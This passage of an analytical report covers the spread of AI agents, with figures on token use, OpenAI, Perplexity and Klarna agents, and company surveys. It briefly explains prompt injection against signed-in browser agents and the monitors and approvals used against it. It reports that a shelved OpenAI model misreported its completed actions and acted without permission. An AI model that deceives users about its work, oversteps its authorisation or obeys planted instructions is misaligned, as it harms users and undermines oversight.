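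| May 2025 | 480 trillion | | | |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | | | |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 7 billion | 300 trillion | 23% |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 19 billion | 820 trillion | 26% |
| October 2026 | | nearly 32 billion | 1.4 quadrillion | |

CRN Asia's *Google’s CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users* quotes Sundar Pichai's figures of 980 trillion and 1.3 quadrillion tokens. AllMind's *Google's latest AI numbers are huge* gives the 3.2 quadrillion figure. Google reported the API rate of 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, and the other API rates come from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Each monthly API figure is the per-minute rate multiplied by the number of minutes in a 30-day month.

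Google's token total grew about 50-fold in the year to May 2025 and nearly sevenfold in the year to May 2026. Outside companies' agents probably didn't drive this growth, because they reach Google's models mainly through the API, whose share of tokens rose only from 23% to 26% in seven months. Token use by Google's own products grew almost as fast and still made up about three-quarters of the total in May. Some of those products are agents, such as the coding tool Antigravity, which had more than 2.4 million weekly users in July, but Google hasn't published their share of the tokens.

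The newest figures cover only Google's API, which now handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than all of Google's services together did a year earlier. If the API still accounted for about a quarter of Google's total in October, Google was processing over 5 quadrillion tokens a month. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, passed 100 trillion API tokens by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That averages about 4 billion a minute.

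API traffic doesn't all come from agents either. In July, Pichai reported that nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. A trillion tokens would cover about 580,000 of the 50-step coding tasks, or about two billion short chat questions. A software company running many agents and a shop with a very busy chatbot could both reach that total, so it can't be used to tell the two kinds of use apart.

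### Search summaries and hidden reasoning

Google's total also includes tokens from AI summaries that users didn't ask for. Google often puts these summaries above search results, and the model reads some of the web pages the search found to write them. If a quarter of the 5 trillion searches a year produced a summary and each summary took 5,000 tokens, the summaries would use about 520 trillion tokens a month, or a sixth of Google's total in May 2026. The quarter and the 5,000 are guesses, but they show how a change to the search page could add hundreds of trillions of tokens a month without anyone delegating a task.

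AI Mode, Google's conversational search, adds more tokens, and it had passed a billion monthly users by July. Each follow-up question sends the earlier conversation back to the model, much as an agent's harness does, though over far fewer steps.

Reasoning has a similar effect. If a reasoning model's answer takes 3,000 tokens, as assumed earlier, a short chat exchange uses more than six times as many tokens as it would without reasoning, though the user still sees a short answer. Google charges API customers for reasoning tokens as output, so its totals almost certainly include them.

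User growth explains only a small part of the growth in tokens. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to 950 million, an increase of 46%. Google's total tokens rose about 2.5-fold in the first seven months of that period. Google must therefore be processing many more tokens per user, search or customer, and agents are one of several possible reasons. In October, Pichai spoke of people using the Gemini app for "complex, multi-step agentic queries", but didn't say what share of queries these were.

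### One request in a hundred

Suppose people send a service 99 short chat questions and one coding task that takes an agent 50 steps and 1.7 million tokens. The coding task accounts for about 97% of the tokens. At Claude Opus 4.6 prices, with caching, it costs $1.45 and the 99 questions cost $0.83 in total, so the coding task accounts for about 64% of the cost. The next table shows the results for different numbers of agent tasks.

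| Agent tasks per 1,000 requests | Share of model calls | Share of cost | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 78% |
| 10 | 34% | 64% | 97% |
| 100 | 85% | 95% | 99.7% |

Agents can account for 78% of a service's tokens when only one request in 1,000 is an agent task and the rest are ordinary questions. As agent tasks become more common, their share of tokens soon nears 100%. If they grew from 10 to 100 per 1,000 requests, their share of tokens would rise by less than three percentage points, while their share of model calls would rise from a third to 85%. The share of model calls is therefore a much better guide to growth at that stage.

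The agent's share of the cost also depends on what the chats are like. If a reasoning model answered each of the 99 questions with 3,000 tokens, the questions would cost about $7.50 in total. The agent's task would still account for 85% of the tokens but only 16% of the cost, if its own steps involved no extra reasoning.

OpenRouter's own figures suggest that the imbalance is real. In October, the average agentic conversation had 112 exchanges of 86,200 tokens each, or about 9.7 million tokens, while the average human conversation had six exchanges of 3,500 tokens each, or 21,000 tokens. One agentic conversation therefore used as many tokens as about 460 human ones. In late November, agentic keys used 8.3 times as many tokens as human keys, which implies about one agentic conversation for every 55 human ones. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages and combines figures from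 two months.

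## Consumer agents in ChatGPT and rival products

OpenRouter's records don't include people who use ChatGPT directly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Most of these users don't write software. OpenAI has offered agents for errands and office work to the public since January 2025 and has already withdrawn two.

### How an agent uses a web page

An agent that shops or books runs the same loop as a coding agent, with a web browser as its main tool. *What It Is, Not What It Says*, a 2026 paper on securing browser agents, describes two ways of presenting a page to the model. In the text version, the harness extracts the page's buttons, links and boxes from its code and numbers them. The model outputs an action such as "click 31", and the harness carries it out. In the visual version, the model receives a picture of the page and outputs the screen position at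 which to click or type.

If someone asks for a campsite for two nights at under $60 a night, the agent opens a booking site, clicks the date box, types the dates and presses search. After each action the harness sends the model a new picture or list, because the page has changed. The agent then sets the price filter, opens a few results, reads the rules and fills in the booking form.

Operator, the agent OpenAI released in January 2025, worked from screenshots. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), this let it use ordinary websites without their owners building a special connection for it. Screenshots also match what the user would see, but a model that misjudges a position can press the wrong button. Giving the model the page as text with numbered elements avoids that problem, though the text may include words that the page hides from human visitors.

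A coding agent can rerun its tests after a mistake, but on a booking site the first sign of a mistake may be the confirmation page, after the user has paid. OpenAI therefore trained Operator to hand the browser back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It was also supposed to ask before placing an order or sending an email, and to refuse bank transactions. On email and financial sites, the user had to watch it work.

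### What each redesign changed

Operator could click and type but was poor at long analysis. Deep research, which OpenAI released in February 2025, searched the web through a text-only browser and wrote long reports, as VentureBeat explains, but it couldn't log in to sites or use their filters. OpenAI noticed that many of the requests people gave Operator were research jobs.

ChatGPT agent combined Operator and deep research in July 2025. It had a visual browser, a text browser, a command line and connections to apps such as Gmail, all on one remote computer, so it could find figures on a website and put them in a spreadsheet. Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan got 400 messages a month and most other paying customers got 40, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

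A year later OpenAI replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, which shares its technology with the coding agent Codex. The *ChatGPT agent* help page now sends visitors to Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that can spend hours on a project, run on a schedule and respond to events such as a new message. Its examples are mostly office tasks, such as budget reviews and sales presentations, while Operator's launch had featured grocery shopping and campsite booking. OpenAI also closed its web browser, Atlas, and moved browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app.

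Since 25 August 2026, Work has been able to continue tasks on some websites after the user signs in and leaves, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The site may stay signed in for the next task. On 29 September OpenAI added "dots", agents that keep working towards a goal between conversations and can text the user about it.

| Product | Where it works | When the user steps in |
|---|---|---|
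| Operator (January 2025) | Remote browser | Logins, payment details, CAPTCHAs, approval of orders and emails |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Remote computer with browsers, a command line and app connections | Logins, approval of purchases, watching while it sends email |
| ChatGPT Work (July 2026) | Remote or built-in browser, connected apps, files on the user's computer | Signing in to a site, approval of reservations and payments |
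| Dots (September 2026) | Its own remote computer | Setting limits in advance, reviewing results |

Each redesign required less supervision from the user. Users seem to want this where they trust the product: more than 70% of people who connected health data to ChatGPT had chosen to let it use the data without asking each time, and OpenAI then made that the default for new connections. Work still asks for approval before it makes a payment, though, and spending money is much riskier than looking up one's own blood test.

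Some errands have moved back into ordinary chat. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has been able to show available tables from OpenTable, Resy and Yelp, and the user picks a time to book. Work doesn't include this search. OpenTable was one of the companies OpenAI worked with on Operator, so a booking that once required an agent to click through a website now takes a question and a tap. This is convenient for diners, but it would hardly count as a shift to agents.

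Google announced its own always-on assistant, Gemini Spark, in May 2026. It keeps working when the user's laptop is off, as dots and Work's scheduled jobs do. Such assistants matter for the computing forecasts because Goldman Sachs expects always-on consumer agents to supply most of the growth in consumer token use by 2030. It's too early to tell from dots whether people want an always-on assistant, because OpenAI is releasing them gradually to Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, and to one tier of business customers. For the first month, dots also didn't count towards usage limits.

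### How many people use agents instead of chat

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., September 2025) sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49% were "asking" for information or advice, 40% were "doing", meaning that the user wanted finished output such as text or code, and 11% were "expressing", such as sharing a feeling. The "doing" share doesn't measure agent use, because it includes people who ask ChatGPT to write a polite email and then copy it into Gmail and send it themselves.

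Press reports described low use of ChatGPT agent in its early months. The monthly allowance would have limited use even among people who liked it, but the product's short life is consistent with those reports.

The newest figures come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which uses OpenAI's own records up to 11 June 2026 to compare Codex with ChatGPT in three groups over 28 days.

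| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People on personal plans | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People on business plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

Codex users are a tiny share of people on personal plans but account for a sixth of the output tokens. If nearly everyone on these plans also uses ChatGPT, the average Codex user produces at least 20 times as much text through Codex as the average person does through ChatGPT. These figures exclude input, which grows as an agent rereads text.

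Codex began as a coding tool, so it is an imperfect guide to consumer agents. The study also counts all use of ChatGPT as chat, including any use of agent mode, and it ends a month before Work appeared. But use of Codex is spreading beyond programmers. Its weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, with faster growth among people who don't develop software. By July more than five million people used it each week, over a million of them for work other than software development.

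In the week before 11 June, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called at least one tool, compared with 60.3% of Codex turns. To match ChatGPT's number of tool-using turns, Codex would need more than a third as many turns overall, and it probably has far fewer because it has so few users. Most tool use in OpenAI's products therefore probably happens in ordinary conversations, where a person asks a question and the model runs a search. Johnston and colleagues warn that a tool call is a poor test of whether the model is acting as an agent.

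The researchers also argue that adoption depends on more than model quality, because the three groups can get much the same models but differ in how much they use agents. Staff at OpenAI have unlimited use, colleagues who share tips, and managers who encourage it. People at home have none of these advantages and probably have fewer tasks worth handing over. Four of the six researchers work for OpenAI and the other two were its paid contractors, and the company has an interest in presenting its staff as a preview of everyone else. That interest is less likely to explain the figure for personal plans, which shows how little has changed for most people.

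### What people asked Comet to do

The AI search company Perplexity launched Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Perplexity, studied hundreds of millions of queries from Comet's first three and a half months. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another app, such as a calendar. Web searches didn't count, so the test is much stricter than OpenAI's, which is based on tool calls.

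Comet had millions of users, though not all of them used its agent. People in digital technology made up 28% of agent users and made 30% of agentic queries. Students made 16% of the queries. Marketing staff and entrepreneurs used the agent disproportionately often, while people in health care, manufacturing and public services used it less. Use per person was also much higher in richer countries.

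People who had access to Comet on launch day made nine times as many agentic queries each as those who got it when it opened to everyone on 2 October. Much of the gap is due to time. The data ends on 22 October, so the first group had up to 105 days to make queries and the later group had 20. Per day of access, the early users made less than twice as many. They were also mostly paying subscribers or people who had joined a waiting list.

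Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36% of agentic queries in Comet, followed by learning and research (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). The most common task, at 9%, was help with course exercises. About 55% of queries were personal, 30% were for work and 16% were for education. The researchers left out company accounts, so work probably makes up a larger share of queries across Comet as a whole.

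People tended to stay with the same kind of task from one query to the next, but over the months use shifted from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers. Yang and colleagues describe this as a move to more cognitive work, which may be right, since people who have seen an agent handle a playlist might then trust it with a report. But timing may also explain some of the shift. The study ran from July to October, when holidays end and courses begin, and Perplexity opened Comet to students around the world on 3 September. A full year of data would help to separate growing trust from seasonal effects.

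*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), a later Perplexity study, compared the company's search product with Computer, a more independent agent, on matched tasks. Johnston and colleagues report that Computer did substantially more of the work, finished sooner and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. People who choose an agent may differ from those who search, and matching the tasks may not fully correct for this.

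Comet provides the best evidence that consumers use an agent for everyday jobs, but it has millions of users compared with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion. None of these figures shows a consumer agent reaching nearly as many people as a chatbot does.

### Why errands are hard to hand over

Website owners may not want agents to visit. Shops earn money from advertisements and suggested extras, which an agent can ignore, and automated visits can overload a site or copy its contents. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that tells automated programs which pages to avoid. It was designed for programs that copy pages in bulk, and it has no way to indicate that a visitor is buying something for a customer. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and needn't obey the file. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, reports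 that the internet company Cloudflare caught Perplexity using undeclared programs to get around blocks, and that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

Sites can also try to detect agents. *FP-Agent* (2026) studies how to recognise seven of them, including ChatGPT agent and Comet, by the traces they leave. Its researchers left out Google's Project Mariner, a browsing agent then in beta, because it couldn't complete their tasks.

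OpenAI has responded mainly by working with site owners. Operator launched with partners including Instacart and DoorDash, and since the end of August 2026 Work has been able to use tools that websites offer directly to agents. For instance, a shop could provide a "search products" tool so that the agent doesn't have to find the search box. This is faster and more reliable than clicking, and it lets the shop decide what agents may do, but it doesn't help with the many sites that never build such tools.

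Agents still need the user to step in for logins and payments, often when the user would most like to be doing something else. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer had to take over the browser to solve a CAPTCHA, which took several attempts. After login, the agent collected and analysed the data, and the login carried over from phone to computer. The reviewer thought the idea was better than its execution. Staying signed in saves the user from repeating these steps, but it also gives the agent access to more accounts.

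In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page or email for an agent to read. A chatbot that follows them may give a bad answer, but an agent signed in to the user's accounts could send private information to a stranger or buy something. OpenAI trains its agents to ignore such instructions, runs another model that watches for suspicious behaviour, and asks the user to approve important actions. It says these measures reduce the risk but doesn't claim they remove it.

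Companies balance safety and convenience differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that ChatGPT agent asked users for approval, while Perplexity's Comet carried on by itself once started. The index also reports finding no published safety evaluation specific to Comet's agent, although Perplexity had published research on prompt injection.

Many errands are quicker to do oneself, even when the agent makes no mistakes. If booking a table takes five minutes by hand, and describing the request, signing in and approving the booking takes three, the agent saves time only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. If comparing insurance policies takes an hour by hand, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes, a success rate above 25% is enough. This may be part of why OpenAI's agents have moved from grocery shopping to office work.

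People also have to know what to ask for. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try typical tasks on Operator and on Manus, a rival agent. They were generally impressed, but they often expected the agents to do things they couldn't. The agents were also bad at recognising their own limits. Both products have since been overtaken, so the study is a better guide to what puts beginners off than to how often today's agents fail.

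### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

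OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standard in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. A Chinese summary of the Journal's report by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra*, describes two main faults. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported which actions it had completed. It also carried out tasks without the user's permission, and in some cases tried to use outside tools and services despite the security risk. The summary doesn't include how often either happened.

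Both faults do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot. A user who has left an agent to do a task relies on its account of what it did, so a false account can hide a failed payment or a deleted file. Approval also works only if the request reaches the user. A harness can enforce some limits whatever the model does, for example by blocking every website that isn't on a list. But OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT agent to ask before a purchase, and that safeguard depends on the model's behaviour. A harness can recognise a payment page fairly easily, but it is much harder to write a rule for whether "sort out my subscriptions" includes cancelling one.

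The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had raised expectations. When OpenAI released it in September, the company called it its most aligned model yet and said that it kept more closely to what users had authorised. In an internal test of risky office tasks, such as sharing a document too widely or deleting data, it caused unintended results 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still added monitoring that could pause a conversation if the agent seemed to have misread its instructions. A more capable successor could complete more work between approvals, so the same rate of overstepping would have done more harm.

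Shelving a finished model just before its developer conference was a setback for OpenAI, so the decision is stronger evidence of a real problem than a safety statement would be. It also shows that a model can be good enough to finish a task and still not be fit to release as an agent. OpenAI introduced dots at the conference the next day, running them on the older GPT-6 Astra.

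## Customer service at Klarna and agents in other companies

Few people use an agent of their own to run errands, but many have dealt with a company's agent. In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets shoppers pay for purchases later, moved most of its customer service chats to an AI assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. The assistant became the best-known example of AI doing paid work outside software. People have since cited it as proof both that agents can replace staff and that they can't.

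### What the assistant does

A customer who has returned a pair of shoes may still have a bill for them. A chatbot that only answers questions would explain how to report a return. To resolve the problem, an assistant has to confirm who the customer is, find the purchase, check whether the shop has recorded the return, pause or correct the bill, and tell the customer. Most of these steps need a tool call to the company's records, so the assistant is an agent, though its tasks are much shorter than a coding agent's. Changing an address takes similar steps, but a mistake could help a thief take over the account.

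At launch, Klarna said the assistant could handle refunds and returns as well as questions. Klarna's headline figures count conversations, so they don't show how often the assistant carried out a task such as a refund and how often it only explained something.

Klarna (2024) reported that in one month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11, and were as satisfied as with human staff. Repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

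The figure of 700 is a workload converted into a number of staff, not a count of people who left. It works out at about 3,300 conversations a month per person, or one every three minutes of the working day. At 11 minutes per chat, handled one at a time, the same work would need about 2,500 people. Klarna's lower number makes sense if staff handled three or four chats at once, or if the 11 minutes included waiting.

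The comparisons with human staff are weaker than they look. Customers could still ask for a person, as Direct Selling News noted, and those with complicated problems were probably more likely to do so. If the assistant got the easier two-thirds of the chats, it would probably have been faster even if it was no better than the staff. Fewer repeat enquiries could also mean that some customers gave up. Klarna could settle this by randomly assigning similar customers to the assistant or a person and comparing the results. All the figures above come from Klarna, and no outside test of the assistant seems to be public.

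### The return to hiring people

In spring 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost in customer service and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again. Siemiatkowski said they would provide "VIP" service while AI handled the easy questions, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna looked for recruits among its own customers, who would log in when demand was high, much as Uber drivers do.

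Kate Leggett, an industry analyst, said Klarna had "overpivoted on their AI strategy". But the assistant's workload kept growing after the change. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). If that is a yearly saving, it is about $70,000 per full-time equivalent. Klarna therefore seems to have added people for the cases the assistant handled badly and left it the cases it handled well.

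Klarna's total staff also fell from about 5,500 in 2022 to below 3,000 in late 2025, mostly because the company didn't replace people who left, according to Computer Weekly. Klarna told investors in February 2026 that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022 while revenue had grown by 104%. These figures are weak evidence of the assistant's effect, because Klarna bought much of its customer service from outside contractors, whose staff don't appear in its headcount, and a company can also shrink because it drops projects or had hired too many people.

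Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) show that revenue rose 27% from a year earlier, while operating costs, excluding those tied to individual transactions, rose 16%. Klarna credits both "AI-enabled productivity gains" and ordinary cost control, but doesn't separate their effects in its discussion of those costs.

On 17 November, Klarna opened another assistant to a small group of early users. It shops, makes bookings and manages returns for the customer through WhatsApp and iMessage, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). The customer service assistant had an advantage because its customers already had a problem and needed some channel to solve it. Klarna now has to persuade people to delegate their shopping, which has been hard for OpenAI and Perplexity too.

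### How companies build agents

Klarna is a single, unusually enthusiastic company. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems already in use or on trial with real users. Respondents could skip questions, so some of the percentages below are based on as few as 31 answers.

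In this survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Under the assumptions used earlier for a coding task, an agent reads about 145,000 tokens in ten steps, a twelfth of what it reads in 50. Agents like these could spread through thousands of companies and still add much less to the demand for chips than a smaller number of coding agents.

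Builders limit their agents in other ways too. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a sequence of steps that people had set in advance. One agent that prepares requests for medical insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each step but can't change the plan. Another agent investigates faults in live computer systems but can only read from them, so it writes a report and leaves the repair to an engineer. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that team confined it to a sandbox with strict automatic tests.

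Reliability is the main reason for this caution, since errors compound over a long task. A fixed sequence also makes it easier to find the step that failed. Some teams had to keep old models running because newer ones broke instructions and tests they had tuned to the old ones. Switching to a better model can make such a team's product worse until the team redoes that tuning.

Experts, operators or users judge whether the output is correct for 74% of the agents, while 52% of agents are checked by another model and 42% by fixed rules (builders could choose more than one method). Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used people. Some of these teams had the model score its confidence in each answer, then sent the doubtful answers to experts and spot-checked the rest. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, and instead compared versions with live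 users or relied on feedback from experts.

The study makes agents look better than they are on the whole, because the researchers found respondents through their own networks and at events for people who build agents, and they left out failed projects by keeping only systems that had reached users. On the other hand, the interviewed teams used older models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Time horizons have grown about twentyfold since o3, so many builders may have raised their limits by now. But a better model doesn't remove the need for a person where there is no quick way to check the work.

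### How many companies run agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey of companies, reports answers from 1,719 people in May and June. McKinsey asked how far each respondent's organisation used AI agents in each business function, from not at all to scaling. It defined an agent as an AI system, built on a large general-purpose model, that takes real actions and can plan and carry out several steps of a job by itself.

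In companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share in smaller companies stayed at 22%. Respondents decided for themselves what "scaling" meant, and a company with one heavily used agent in its IT department counts the same as one with agents in every department. The shares for any single function are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing.

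McKinsey's definition is also hard to apply. The insurance agent above carries out several steps, but people planned them, so one respondent might count it as an agent and another might not. Other surveys measure different things, and articles about agents often present their results side by side. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares McKinsey's results with records from Ramp, a company that handles business payments. Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, has asked about AI in general and about agents that need no supervision.

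| Survey or data | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% of large companies, 22% of smaller ones |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Scaling chatbots across the organisation | 47% |
| Ramp, from Benaich, September 2026 | Paying for any AI product or service that month | 55.9% of US businesses in its data |
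| Gartner (2026), January–April 2026 | Scaling any AI across several business units, or an "AI-first" approach | 22% |
| Gartner (2025), May–June 2025 | Considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight | 15% of managers of business software |

Gartner's 15% includes managers who were only considering fully autonomous agents, yet it is lower than McKinsey's figures for companies that were already scaling agents. Gartner's survey is a year older, but much of the difference must come from the restriction to "fully autonomous" agents. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied would not qualify, because a person checks their work.

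Chatbots are still more widely used than agents. In McKinsey's survey, 47% of respondents were scaling chatbots across the whole organisation, compared with about 20% for agents.

The benefits are clearer to individuals than to companies. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. These answers cover all AI, not just agents. Staff who save an hour a day don't raise profits unless the company uses that hour well. Fourteen percent reported that AI had helped to shrink the workforce over the past year, compared with the 32% who had expected it to in 2025.

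### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In June 2025, Gartner forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Anushree Verma, a Gartner analyst, said most of the projects were early experiments "mostly driven by hype". Gartner also accused sellers of "agent washing", or renaming chatbots and older automation software as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. Some of the cancelled projects could therefore involve renamed chatbots rather than agents that failed.

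The 40% forecast is a judgment by Gartner's analysts. Gartner published it alongside a poll of 3,412 people who had attended one of its webinars, but asked them only how much their organisations had invested, not about cancellations. Of those polled, 19% said their organisations had invested significantly and 42% said cautiously. Gartner still expected the use of agents to grow. In the same announcement, it forecast that a third of business software would include them by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024.

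With a year left, Gartner is standing by the forecast. An analyst at its Japanese branch used it in a talk in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). No count of cancelled agent projects seems to be public, so the best available evidence is about AI projects in general:

- Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of companies' computer systems in late 2025. Only 28% of their AI projects fully succeeded and met expectations for returns, and 20% failed outright.
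- Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, reports that only 3% of organisations had reached their goals for productivity and savings from AI.
- Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals.

The last figure counts firms, including any that dropped just one project out of 50, so it can't confirm a forecast that 40% of projects will end. The 20% outright failure rate is more comparable, and some of the 52% of projects that neither failed nor fully succeeded could still end before 2028.

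Some evidence already supports the reasons Gartner gave for its forecast, but it is too early to check the number. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI, and GitHub's customers found in June that an agent can use up a budget quickly. The figure for profits stayed at 37%, which fits the complaint about unclear value. Yet 60% of respondents expected to spend more on AI in the coming year, and large companies scaled more agents than before. It is normal to cancel many projects and expand the ones that work when adopting a technology, so the forecast could come true without slowing the shift to agents.

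### Why software came first

Software work accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample of agents built on its models, far more than any other field. The usual explanation is that a program can test the result, a bad change is easy to undo, and the whole job happens on a computer. Automatic tests also help AI companies train the models. The builders whom Pan and colleagues interviewed described coding as a rare case in which compiling a program and running its tests quickly show whether it works.

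Customer service meets these conditions only in part. A chat takes place entirely on a computer. A program can check that a refund went to the right order, but not whether the customer deserved it or understood the answer. A company can reverse a wrong refund, but doing so may lose it the customer. The explanation therefore predicts that agents will handle routine requests and people will handle disputes, which is roughly how Klarna ended up dividing the work.

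But the explanation can't account for the timing, because Klarna's assistant was handling two-thirds of the company's customer service chats a year before Anthropic released Claude Code. Customer service had other advantages. The tasks are short, so errors have less room to compound, and the company gets millions of similar ones. Customers who aren't satisfied can ask for a person. They also check the assistant's answers on their own time, whereas a programmer's employer pays for the time spent reviewing an agent's code.

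In finance, nobody can run a program to find out whether a bank should have made a loan or an insurer should have approved a treatment. The team behind the medical insurance agent learns about mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients, and a delay can't be undone. Finance is not as far behind as the usual explanation would suggest. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 44% of the agents served finance and banking, almost as many as the 48% in technology, though an agent could belong to several fields and the sample isn't representative. McKinsey's results also fit the usual explanation poorly, since software engineering was slightly behind IT and knowledge management.

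So the three conditions explain how long an agent can work alone better than they explain which companies adopt one. A coding agent can run for 50 steps because tests catch many of its errors along the way. The insurance agent does three fixed tasks and hands doubtful cases to an expert. A bank and a software company can both use agents, but the software company's agents use far more tokens and do far more of the work between human decisions.

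Good measurements of agents on paid work outside software are scarce because an expert has to judge every result. The 28% success rate in Gartner's survey comes from managers' reports about whole projects, in a field close to software, and covers AI of every kind. Epoch AI's trial this autumn, on tasks from its own work, was smaller but more direct, and none of the six models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. An expert may still be able to correct a model's draft faster than write one, but Epoch, like most of the companies in the study by Pan and colleagues, would need a person to check the work before using it.
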